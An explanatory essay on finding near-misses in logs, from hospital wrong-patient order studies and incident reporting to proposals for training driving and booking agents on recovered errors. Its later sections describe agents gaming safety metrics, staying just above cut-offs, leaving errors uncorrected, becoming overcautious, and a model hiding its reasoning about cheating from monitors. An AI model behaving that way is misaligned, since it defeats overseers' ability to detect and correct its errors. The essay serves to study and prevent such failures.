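In hospitals, a near-miss is often an error that somebody caught. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety* gives the example of clinicians who order the wrong dose of a drug and realise it before the error reaches the patient. An agent can also catch its own errors. Suppose a booking agent cancels the wrong customer's flight, restores it and then cancels the right one. No overseer stepped in, so training gets no intervention label, but the log records the reversal. Hospitals have learned to search their records for such reversals and to measure how many errors their staff never report.

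### Orders for the wrong patient

Clinicians in most US hospitals order drugs and tests on a computer, and sometimes they have the wrong patient's record open. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched order logs for these mistakes using a measure called retract-and-reorder. It looks for three events in sequence:

1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
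2. The same clinician withdraws it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the clinician places the same order for a different patient.

The researchers telephoned the clinicians to find out how often this sequence meant an error. They called within 6 to 12 hours, according to *Measure Worksheet 2723*, a US National Quality Forum review of the measure. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders, or 76% (95% interval 71% to 82%). Adelman and colleagues then applied the measure to a year of records from four hospitals. After allowing for false alarms, they estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 in every 100,000.

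The calls also revealed causes that the log couldn't show. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, based on the calls, 80.6% of the errors were attributed to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking on the neighbouring name in a list, the cause that earlier focus groups and surveys had suggested.

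Events that meet shorter time limits are more likely to be real errors. In a later check at another hospital system, clinicians confirmed as errors 77% of the events that met the 10-minute limits but only 29% of those with longer delays of up to 30 minutes. NQF reports that 73% of all events in the wider window fall within the 10-minute limits. Out of 100 events, the shorter limits would therefore keep 73, including about 56 errors, and drop 27, including about 8 errors. This would remove more than a quarter of the flags but only about an eighth of the errors.

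In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, Adelman (2022) extended the method to orders that a clinician withdrew within 30 minutes and replaced within the next 10. The new order was for the same patient, with one detail changed.

| Pattern in the log | Events checked | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patient, within 10 minutes | 245 | 188 | 77% |
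| Different patient, longer delay | 84 | 24 | 29% |
| Different dose (by at least 10%) | 279 | 214 | 77% |
| Different frequency | 118 | 103 | 87% |
| Different route, such as oral to intravenous | 108 | 92 | 85% |
| Any order withdrawn within 30 minutes | 344 | 260 | 76% |

The last row suggests that a quick withdrawal usually indicates an error, whatever the clinician does next. The replacement order helps mainly by showing what kind of error it was. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers called only the clinicians they could reach during weekday office hours, and some may not have admitted a mistake.

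### What a falling count means

With thousands of events to count, researchers could test ways to prevent the errors. Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two safeguards, described in Columbia University's *Our Impact*, across 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click to confirm them. Another had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A third group had neither. The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), and entering the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

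However, the measure counts only the errors that clinicians notice and correct. Suppose clinicians make 100 wrong-patient orders and notice 80 of them. The log then shows 80 events, and 20 errors go unnoticed. A 40% fall, to 48 events, could mean either of two things:

- Clinicians now make 60 errors and still notice 80% of them, so 12 go unnoticed.
- Clinicians still make 100 errors but notice only 48, so 52 go unnoticed.

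The first explanation is much more plausible for this trial, because re-entering the details makes clinicians check the patient before they order anything. But the count alone can't rule out the second. A reviewer whose comments NQF published similarly wrote that it was unclear how the measure relates to errors that reach patients. Spector and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that near-misses have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times as often, so a trial can collect enough of them to detect a difference.

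One later trial found no benefit from a safeguard that national guidance recommended. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to have either one patient's record open at a time or up to four. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions with the restriction and 88.0 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Although the trial covered 12 million orders, its test of the restriction was weakened because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of sessions.

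Other studies used the measure without randomly assigning clinicians. When a neonatal unit began including the mother's first name in newborns' names, so that "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds at a children's hospital system when the record included a photograph of the patient. Either result could partly reflect other differences between the groups or periods compared.

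Results also depend on which trace of a near-miss one counts. Lambert (2022) studied alerts that prompted clinicians to record what condition a drug was for. Wrong-patient retract-and-reorder events didn't change significantly, but "abandon-and-reorder" events, in which a clinician drops an unfinished order and then places it for another patient, rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. The alerts may have caught errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or they may have led clinicians to abandon orders that were fine. Asking the clinicians about a sample of these events could help distinguish the two.

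### Searching for actions that an agent undid

A developer could search an agent's log in the same way. This is a proposal, since the hospital studies tested the method on clinicians and not on software agents. For the booking agent, it might have four steps:

1. Find a mutating tool call (one that changes stored data) that the agent soon reversed.
2. Look for a similar call shortly afterwards with one detail changed, such as the customer, flight or date.
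3. Ask the user within minutes what they had wanted.
4. Calculate the share of events that were errors, and adjust the time limits to balance false alarms against missed errors.

The hospitals' 10-minute limits probably won't suit an agent that makes dozens of calls in that time. A limit on the number of steps between the two calls may work better, but the developer would have to find the right number by checking events with users.

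Asking within minutes would be faster than the hospital researchers' calls and should be feasible if the customer is still in the conversation. The most common false alarm would probably be a customer who changes their mind. If someone asks for a Tuesday flight and then prefers Wednesday, the agent makes the same pattern of calls as if it had misread the date. The conversation will often show which happened, so the developer needs to ask only about unclear cases. An open question such as "Which flight did you want?" is better than asking whether the agent made a mistake, because the customer may not know what the agent did. Spector and colleagues also recommend open questions, but to make it easier for clinicians to discuss errors.

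The developer could also ask the agent for an explanation, but the explanation may be wrong. Some hospital software makes clinicians choose a reason when they cancel an order. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews studies that checked these reasons. Between 70% and 93% of the orders that clinicians marked as mistakes really were mistakes. The stated reason was less reliable. It was accurate in 70% to 80% of cases in two of the studies, and in a third, "wrong patient" was accurate only 48% of the time.

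When an agent can't reverse an action, such as sending an email, it may still send a correction, so the search should include second messages and compensating payments. A car that starts to change lane and then swings back leaves a similar trace, although it may just be responding sensibly to a vehicle that has appeared.

As with the late-braking car, training should penalise the error but not the recovery. Otherwise the agent might learn to leave its mistakes uncorrected, which would be worse for customers and would remove evidence of the errors.

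The comparison with hospitals fails when an agent never notices its error, because there is then no undo to find. Even clinicians notice some kinds of error much more often than others. Adelman found that the clinician who placed the order caught 93% of the confirmed wrong-patient errors, whereas pharmacists and other colleagues caught a substantial share of the wrong doses, frequencies and routes. People have no reason to undo an order when they believe their plan is correct. Mistaken plans, such as failing to adjust a dose for the patient's weight, caused between 62% and 69% of the dose, frequency and route errors. By contrast, 97% of wrong-patient orders were slips or lapses, in which the clinician had the right plan but carried it out wrongly.

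The same is true of the booking agent that takes the customer's word for the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the agent has nothing to reverse, even if it later rereads the policy. Searching for undone actions can therefore find errors that the agent recovered from, but finding lucky successes requires another method, such as searching for skipped lookups. An agent that undoes very little may be careful, or it may be failing to notice its mistakes.

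Agents may also make a different mix of errors from clinicians. An agent that handles one conversation at a time doesn't get interrupted by colleagues, so it may rarely confuse two customers. If most of its errors come from mistaken plans instead, it will undo fewer of them. Hospitals offer little guidance on making agents better at noticing their own errors, because Garrod and colleagues found hardly any data on how clinicians discover theirs.

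### How much do voluntary reports miss?

Log searches can find far more errors than staff report. In 2003, voluntary reports from 120 US hospitals recorded an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital over seven months. The log search by Adelman and colleagues implies about 1,300 per hospital in a year. These were different hospitals at different times, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

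Hospital incident reporting systems also miss many harmful events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* is a 2012 review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It started with harmful events that an earlier review had found in a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for people over 65 (Roehr 2012, *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events*). The inspector general asked the hospitals for their incident reports on these events and found that only an estimated 14% were in the reporting systems.

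Hospital administrators said that staff hadn't considered 61% of the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. If the administrators were right, most of the missing reports were missing because staff didn't recognise that there was anything to report, so protecting people who report, as aviation does, would help with only some of them. Asking an agent to report its own mistakes has the same limitation, because it can't report the ones it doesn't recognise.

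In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of detecting harm in the records of 795 patients at three hospitals. One was a trigger tool, a list of signs that something may have gone wrong, such as an order for an antidote. Reviewers who find one of these signs examine that part of the record more closely. Of 393 harmful events, the trigger tool found 354 (90%), automated indicators found 35 (9%) and voluntary reports found 4 (1%).

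Detection has probably improved since then, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that hospitals still missed half of the harm in its sample. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because it counts events that hospitals found in other ways. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 events that hospitals captured, and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. They had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events that had enough information to judge.

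England now uses a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which replaced an older reporting system. It still depends on staff noticing and recording events, so its totals, like counts of pilots' reports to NASA, miss any that go unnoticed or unrecorded.

One proposal for agents is for the developer to compile a list of triggers that are easy to find, such as a person restoring a record that the agent changed, or a customer contacting the airline again about the same booking within a day. Reviewers would then read the full log of each flagged run. A second proposal is to use this search to estimate how many errors users fail to report.

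Suppose users report 40 errors, the trigger search finds 150, and 30 errors appear in both lists. The search found 30 of the 40 reported errors, or 75%. If it is equally good at finding unreported ones, the total is 150/0.75, or 200, so users reported 20% of them. In general, if the two sources find *n*₁ and *n*₂ errors and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The formula assumes that each source is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other source found it. This often won't hold, because obvious errors are easier for both sources to find. If the search finds 75% of the reported errors but only 50% of the unreported ones, the 120 unreported errors it found imply 240 unreported errors. Adding the 40 reported errors gives a total of 280, compared with the formula's estimate of 200. Neither source would find an error that users can't see and that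 sets off no trigger, so the developer would still need to audit a random sample of runs.

### Counting the women who nearly died

Maternity care uses "near-miss" in another sense. Under the World Health Organization's criteria, a maternal near-miss is a woman who nearly died but survived a complication during pregnancy, during childbirth or within 42 days of the end of the pregnancy. To count, she must have had a failing organ or organ system, which doctors can recognise in three ways:

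- **Clinical signs,** such as shock or gasping for breath.
- **Laboratory results,** such as a very low platelet count.
- **Treatment,** such as dialysis for sudden kidney failure or a transfusion of at least five units of red blood cells.

These women came to serious harm, so they wouldn't count as near-misses in the sense used for agents so far. The criteria are useful because they fix in advance how severe an event must be, without asking a reviewer to imagine what might have happened. They also make it possible to calculate a mortality index:

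mortality index = deaths / (deaths + near-misses).

If one hospital has 10 deaths and 190 near-misses, its index is 5%. Another with 10 deaths and 40 near-misses has an index of 20%. By these counts, a woman with a life-threatening complication is four times as likely to die at the second hospital. The second hospital may provide worse care, or more of the women may arrive too late to save. It may also fail to detect some of its near-misses, for example because it can't run the laboratory tests.

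A developer could calculate a similar index for an agent, as the share of severe events that ended in harm, although this too is only a proposal. For the booking agent, a severe event might be any wrongful cancellation that changed the database. It would count as harm if the customer lost money or missed a flight, and as a near-miss if someone restored the booking in time. For a car, a severe event might be any time it needed nearly all of its braking power to avoid contact, and harm would be a collision. The index would measure how well the later barriers prevent harm once a severe event has begun.

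With few events, the index will be imprecise. If 4 of 50 wrongful cancellations harmed a customer, the index is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%. The index also depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for near-misses. If a better search found 50 more wrongful cancellations that harmed no customer, the index would drop to 4% even though the agent was no safer. The developer should therefore recalculate the index for earlier periods whenever the search changes.

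The index should also appear alongside the number of severe events per 1,000 tasks. An agent that makes half as many wrongful cancellations is better, but its index will stay the same if customers still suffer harm in 8% of them. If the number of wrongful cancellations stays the same but staff restore more bookings in time, the index will fall even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

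## How should recovered close calls enter training, and does it help?

A near-miss usually contains both a mistake and the action that made up for it. In the braking scene, the car responds late and stops 1.9 m short. The late response fills eight log rows and the braking fills 21. If a developer penalises all 29 rows equally, 72% of the penalty falls on the braking, and the agent may learn not to brake hard when it has to.

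### Splitting the error from the recovery

We can use the reachability margin to split the log into approach and recovery. Here, the margin is the gap that would be left if the car braked as hard as it could from that moment on. It shrinks from 13.9 m to 1.9 m during the late response, then stays there while the car brakes. The rows where the margin shrinks belong to the approach, and the recovery starts when it levels off.

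Any car that approaches a queue loses some margin, so a shrinking margin isn't always a mistake. Replay can show how much each row matters. If response times again average 0.8 s with a standard deviation of 0.15 s, each row's label can be the chance of a collision given what the car has done so far.

| Time since the start | What the car is doing | One label for the event | Label for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
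| 0.5 s | Not yet braking | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 s | Not yet braking | 20% | 22% |
| 0.7 s | Not yet braking | 20% | 26% |
| Just before 0.8 s | Not yet braking | 20% | 39% |
| 0.8 s to 2.9 s | Braking hard | 20% | About 0% |

The last row assumes that the road stays dry and the car keeps braking as hard as it did. With these labels, the danger rises as the car delays braking and disappears when it brakes.

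The developer can then use the recovery as a demonstration, leaving out the approach rows. For each braking row, training minimises −log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability the policy gives the logged action *a* in state *s*. This makes hard braking more likely when an obstacle is that close. The developer should check each recovery for new dangers before using it, because some aren't worth copying, such as a swerve that avoids the vehicle ahead but nearly hits a cyclist.

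If luck prevented the harm, as when the booking agent cancels a reservation on a truthful customer's word, there is no recovery to keep.

### Three ways to train on the labels

One option is to train a classifier that estimates the probability *q* that an action is dangerous. With a soft label *p*, the loss is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)],

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For the row just before the brakes come on, *p* is 0.39. An estimate of 39% gives a loss of 0.67, and an estimate of 1% gives 1.80. If the developer had labelled the row "safe" because nobody intervened, *p* would be 0, and the losses would be 0.49 and 0.01. Training would then push the estimate towards zero. Once trained, the classifier can block actions, as in the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, or the developer can subtract a multiple of *q* from the agent's reward.

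The estimates will be wrong if the training set contains too many dangerous segments. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 1.5 s flagged 180 dangerous segments and 1,200 safe ones in a log of 10,000, and missed 20 dangerous ones. Suppose the developer keeps all 1,380 flagged segments and a random tenth of the other 8,620. The training set has 2,242 segments, about 182 of them dangerous. That is 8%, compared with 2% in the log. To correct this, the developer can weight each segment *i* by

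*w*ᵢ = 1/*k*ᵢ,

where *k*ᵢ is the chance that the segment entered the training set. The flagged segments count once and the others ten times, which brings the share back to 2%.

These weights matter because the search flags a segment by its lowest time-to-collision, but the classifier must score an action before that point. Two approaches may look identical when the action is scored, even though only one later falls below the cut-off. Without weights, the training data would contain too many approaches that fell below it, and the classifier would overestimate the danger of both kinds. The weights also make the result depend more on chance, because each dangerous segment that the search missed now counts as ten.

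A developer can also train the policy directly on a preference between the logged action *a*⁻ and a safer action *a*⁺ found by replay. A common loss for this is

−log σ(β[log(π(*a*⁺|*s*)/π₀(*a*⁺|*s*)) − log(π(*a*⁻|*s*)/π₀(*a*⁻|*s*))]).

Here π₀ is the policy before this training, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and β sets how quickly the loss levels off as the preference grows. At the start, π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of braking and halves the probability of carrying on.

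A preference label only requires knowing that the other action was safer than the logged one, not how dangerous the logged action was. However, the loss depends only on how likely the safer action is relative to the logged one. If the safer action was braking and the logged one was carrying on, the loss can fall even when braking becomes less likely, as long as carrying on becomes less likely still. The agent may then take a third action that nobody has checked.

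For the booking agent, *a*⁻ is cancelling at once and *a*⁺ is reading the reservation first. Both lead to the same refund in the logged conversation, so the developer has to compare them in a copy of the database where the customer's claim is false. Otherwise, the extra lookup will seem unnecessary.

### Why more routine data doesn't help much

Ordinary experience is a very inefficient way for an agent to learn to handle danger, and Liu and Feng (2024) explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Each example in a training batch pushes a neural network's parameters in some direction, and training follows the average push. The pushes from routine examples may cancel out on average, but in any one batch they cancel only roughly, leaving noise.

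Suppose 2% of segments are dangerous and each pushes a parameter by +1, while each routine segment pushes it by +1 or −1 at random. In a batch of 100, the dangerous segments contribute about +2, but the random error is about 10, so the batch will often move the parameter the wrong way. If the developer sets the routine pushes to zero, the expected total is still +2 and the random error falls to 1.4.

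Liu and Feng prove a general version, defining the rarity *r* of dangerous events as −log₁₀ of their probability. If routine examples cancel out on average, and the average squared push is the same for routine and dangerous examples, including the routine ones multiplies the variance by at least 10^*r*. This factor is 50 in the example, where *r* is 1.7, and a million for events that make up one example in a million. Liu and Feng add that the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one, while existing ways of rebalancing data usually handle less than a thousand to one.

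The theorem seems to support training on dangerous events alone, but only if routine data contains nothing useful to learn. In Liu and Feng's main example, simulated cars are trained to challenge a self-driving car under test, and uneventful moments contain little information about how to do that. The self-driving car itself still has to stay in its lane and stop at red lights, which routine data can help it learn. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of takeover data when training a driving model. The model drove best when 20% of its training samples came from takeovers and the second before them, and worst when all of them did.

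Liu and Feng (2022) had already argued in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that crashes alone wouldn't be enough either. To learn how to avoid crashes, an agent needs examples of success as well as failure. In one form of reinforcement learning, for example, the agent tries eight actions from the same moment, and training makes each action more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the average. If all eight end in a crash, with a reward of −1, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. If two avoid the crash and get 0, the average is −0.75, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

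Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* that a self-driving car learns little from a crash it can't escape, such as when four other cars close in on it from every side. They trained simulated cars on a straight stretch of motorway to get close to the self-driving car and obstruct it, with a penalty for hard impacts. They then trained the self-driving car to cope, and alternated between the two. The resulting near-misses suit the car's current ability, but the researchers designed the opponents, which may not create the dangers that the car meets on real roads.

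### What the Michigan study found

Liu's group at the University of Michigan has since tested whether near-misses improve training, in a 2026 *Nature Communications* study. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports that training on both near-misses and crashes improved safety performance by 90%. Liu says near-misses happened a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing, so they provide far more examples. He also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training a car to handle one dangerous situation brings back another side of the same problem later or creates a new one.

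It's hard to tell how much of the 90% comes from the near-misses, because Michigan Engineering doesn't state the baseline or define safety performance. Suppose a car crashes in 10 of every 1,000 difficult tests before the extra training, in 4 after training on crashes alone, and in 1 after training on crashes and near-misses. Crashes fall by 90% compared with the original car, but by 75% compared with the car trained only on crashes. If crash-only training had cut crashes to 2, adding near-misses would reduce them by only 50%.

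Michigan Engineering also attributes the 90% figure to simulation data in one place and to tests at Mcity, the university's test track, in another. A track test with a real vehicle would be stronger evidence that the training works outside the simulator, although a track can't safely reproduce every kind of crash.

The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars* describes a method that generates valuable training situations in simulation and prioritizes them, although Michigan Engineering mentions real near-misses as well. The study therefore supports training on near-misses more than it supports recovering them from logs, where the labels would contain more mistakes.

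### Learning from the second before a takeover

Gao and colleagues address the late response directly. They started with SimLingo, a driving model that generates a short sentence about what to do and then plans a path and speed to match. It drove in a simulator while a rule-based expert program, which had complete information about the simulated world, monitored it. The expert took over for 2.5 s if any of three things happened:

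- The model was following another vehicle and failed to slow down for 0.5 s after the expert would have.
- A collision was less than 1 s away at the present speed and direction.
- The model was stuck in heavy traffic because it had missed its chances to change lane.

After a takeover, the model can learn from the expert's driving. In the second before it, there is no expert driving to copy, so the researchers provided only a sentence, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The loss for each sample is

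*L* = *L*_language + (1 − *m*) · *L*_driving,

where *m* is 1 in the second before the takeover and 0 otherwise. Setting *m* to 1 removes the driving term, so the model doesn't learn to copy its own late response.

Using the action the agent should take as the label also makes the split less critical. "Stop now" is correct both before the car brakes and while it is braking. If the label were only "dangerous", training would penalise the braking too if the developer put the split in the wrong place.

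The researchers then rebuilt the scenes around each takeover and used reinforcement learning to look for better responses. The model produced eight responses to the same moment, and a simple simulation ran each for 2 s, penalising collisions and distance from the expert's path. Gao and colleagues added this step because methods that only train a model to prefer the expert's actions don't let it explore alternatives.

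After three rounds, the model's driving score on a test of 220 simulated routes rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and the share of routes it completed in time without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The evidence for labelling the last second before a takeover is weaker. In the first round, adding those labels raised the average time-to-collision from 7.53 s to 7.99 s, but the success rate rose only from 68.0% to 68.4%, a difference of less than one route in 220. The average time-to-collision covers every road user within 100 m ahead that the car was closing on, so it could have risen because the car stayed further from vehicles that were never a danger.

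### Taking over at the last recoverable moment

A warning such as "slow down" may require very different paths and speeds depending on how close the danger is. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated a specific path and speed for each moment before a collision. They first simulated plans from the same expert program that Gao and colleagues had used, starting shortly before a collision, and about 30% of the plans still led to one. One reason was that the expert usually braked along its planned route, even when there was no longer room to stop.

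Their system shifts the path sideways in small steps and, at junctions, also tries continuing at a quarter or half of the current speed. It simulates each combination for a short time and keeps only those that avoid a collision and stay within the permitted lanes. A developer who recovers near-misses from a log should run a similar check on an alternative action before labelling it "safer", because an expert's choice may be no better than the agent's.

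They collected training data in two separate runs. In the first, the expert took over after the model had crashed, left its lane or broken a traffic rule, and the researchers kept the moments leading up to the failure. In the second, the expert took over when emergency braking would no longer prevent a collision but a different path still could. They needed separate runs because an early takeover would have prevented some of the failures the first run was meant to collect.

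Like Gao and colleagues, they improved SimLingo. On the same 220-route test, the driving score rose by 5.3 points and the success rate by 6.2 percentage points, which they consider roughly equal to the earlier method's results. On a test with longer routes, the score doubled from 22 to 44. On a test of unfamiliar situations, the success rate rose from 55% to 66%. This is encouraging because a model that had only memorised its training scenes probably wouldn't improve there. All of this happened in simulation, and other road users didn't react to the car when the system compared plans.

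Neither method would have used the braking scene as a near-miss. Under Gao and colleagues' rules, the expert would probably have taken over after 0.5 s, before the car could recover. Under Zhong and colleagues' rules, there would have been no takeover and no failure to collect, because braking still worked after 0.8 s. A developer with an existing log could borrow the planning step. The system could start from each row of the late response and search for a path and speed that would have kept a comfortable margin, and the agent could learn from that plan. Nobody has yet shown that this works on logged near-misses.

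### Keeping credit for the recovery away from the error

Rewarding a recovery can encourage the mistake that made it necessary. A bonus for braking hard would spread back to earlier steps, as the penalty for an intervention does in RLIF. The agent could then learn to earn the bonus by responding late.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had to solve this problem in Q-OIL, their method for training robots on human corrections. Q-OIL gives the robot a bonus *b* for each step in which a person corrects it. With a single estimate of value, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led people to step in. They therefore train two estimates towards different targets:

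*Q*_task: *r* + γ*Q*_task(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q*_bonus: *r* + *b* + γ*Q*_task(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for the task, γ is the discount for each step of delay, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The robot's policy learns from *Q*_bonus. But both targets take future value from *Q*_task, which contains no bonuses, so a bonus affects only the step in which the robot receives it.

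Teegavarapu and colleagues chose a bonus because people's corrections were often mediocre. In their data, the fully trained robot generally chose actions at least as good as the human ones, and sometimes solved the task differently, for example by grasping an object from the other side. The bonus encourages the robot to try what people did without treating it as the best action, though the policy also learns partly by imitation. As people intervene less, the bonuses become rarer and the ordinary reward dominates. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

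The same separation should also work for near-misses. A penalty for the late response could go into *Q*_task, because the mistake may have begun several steps earlier and the agent should learn to avoid the whole approach. A bonus for the braking would go only into *Q*_bonus. This extension of Q-OIL still needs testing, since the original method rewards a person's corrections, not the agent's own recoveries.

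Q-OIL learned from interventions by real people and by a simulated overseer, and the two driving methods learned from a simulated expert with perfect information. None of the three used near-misses recovered from a log. Their results show how to use labels once a developer has them, but their labels were probably much cleaner than those a search of old logs would produce.

### When false labels make an agent too cautious

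Of the 1,380 segments flagged by the 1.5 s cut-off, 1,200 were safe. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each flagged segment, 87% of the penalty falls on safe driving. The gentle stop described earlier might be one of those segments. An agent penalized for such stops may learn to leave a large gap in every queue or to slow down long before it needs to. Liu and Feng warn of a similar effect when a car wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will step into its path.

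Soft labels reduce the penalty on safe driving, but they reduce the penalty on dangerous driving by the same proportion. If every flagged segment is labelled 0.13, the share of flagged segments that are dangerous, the total penalty falls from 1,200 to 156 on safe driving and from 180 to 23 on dangerous driving. To penalise dangerous driving without penalising safe driving, the developer needs a measure that separates them better, such as required deceleration, or people who review the flagged segments.

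Correct labels can cause excess caution too if they depend on something the agent couldn't observe. Suppose an expert program brakes for a child hidden behind a parked van. The agent's camera shows only the van, so the agent may learn to brake for parked vans. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues limited their expert's view to match the model's. Reviewers labeling a log can mark a hidden danger as real without counting the agent's failure to react as an error.

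Excess caution is fairly easy to detect if the developer measures progress as well as safety. Gao and colleagues found that retraining caused almost no change in their model's speed relative to the surrounding traffic, so it hadn't become safer by driving slowly. With a hand-written rule that pushes the car forward after it has been stationary for too long turned off, the original model ran out of time on 12.4% of routes and the retrained one on 9.2%. Their training data included takeovers for getting stuck, which probably helped balance the takeovers for danger. A developer who adds near-miss labels for a booking agent could likewise add examples in which the agent refused a legitimate request or asked for the same information twice.

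### Staying just above the cut-off

With a fixed cut-off of 1.5 s, an agent that raises its lowest time-to-collision from 1.4 s to 1.6 s avoids the whole penalty but becomes only slightly safer. With a soft label that changes gradually with the margin, the penalty falls only as much as the estimated risk does.

The agent may also find dangerous behaviour that the measure can't detect. For example, time-to-collision is infinite for a car that follows 5 m behind another at exactly the same speed. If both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leading car brakes at 7 m/s², they collide after about 1.3 s, even if the following car brakes equally hard 0.8 s after the leader. Required deceleration also misses the danger, because it is zero until the gap begins to close. Training an agent to avoid low time-to-collision or high required deceleration could therefore teach it to tailgate.

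To detect this, the developer needs to test outcomes that the labelling rule didn't define. For the car, the developer could replay ordinary driving, make the vehicle ahead brake suddenly, and count collisions. Suppose flagged near-misses fall from 200 to 20 after training, but collisions fall only from 20 to 18 per 1,000 replays. The agent has then mostly learned to avoid the flags. If collisions also fell by about 90%, the developer could be much more confident that the agent had learned to drive more safely.

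By this standard, the success rate that Gao and colleagues report is more convincing than the increase in average time-to-collision. One of their rules limits time-to-collision directly, by triggering a takeover when a collision is less than 1 s away at constant velocity. The success rate depends less directly on that rule because it measures whether the agent completes a route without a violation.

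The booking agent could pass a check for missing lookups by opening every reservation and ignoring what it finds. The developer can test for this by running cases where the customer's claim is false and counting wrongful cancellations. If lookups become more common but wrongful cancellations don't become rarer, the agent has learned to look up reservations without using the results.

### Concealing the evidence

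An agent can also avoid penalties by making its near-misses harder to detect. This risk is greater for an agent whose log contains its own explanations than for a car, whose speed and distance sensors work independently of its driving policy. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that strongly penalising a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide those thoughts and keep cheating. If a developer finds near-misses by searching a booking agent's reasoning for signs of doubt, then penalises those near-misses, the agent may stop expressing doubt but still skip the lookup.

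Penalties are safer when based on records the agent can't write or alter, such as the airline's record of which reservations the agent opened. The developer can use the agent's explanations to find cases worth examining without penalising what they contain, just as aviation keeps self-reports apart from penalties. This gives up some training signal, because a problem that appears only in the explanations can't lead to a penalty.

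Developers should also keep at least one detection method, such as human review of randomly chosen segments, out of training and use it only to test the finished agent. The test loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose it wrongly passes 5% of unsafe versions. If a team tries 20 independent versions, all of them unsafe, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team should record how many versions it has tried and check the chosen one on new segments with a different set of reviewers.
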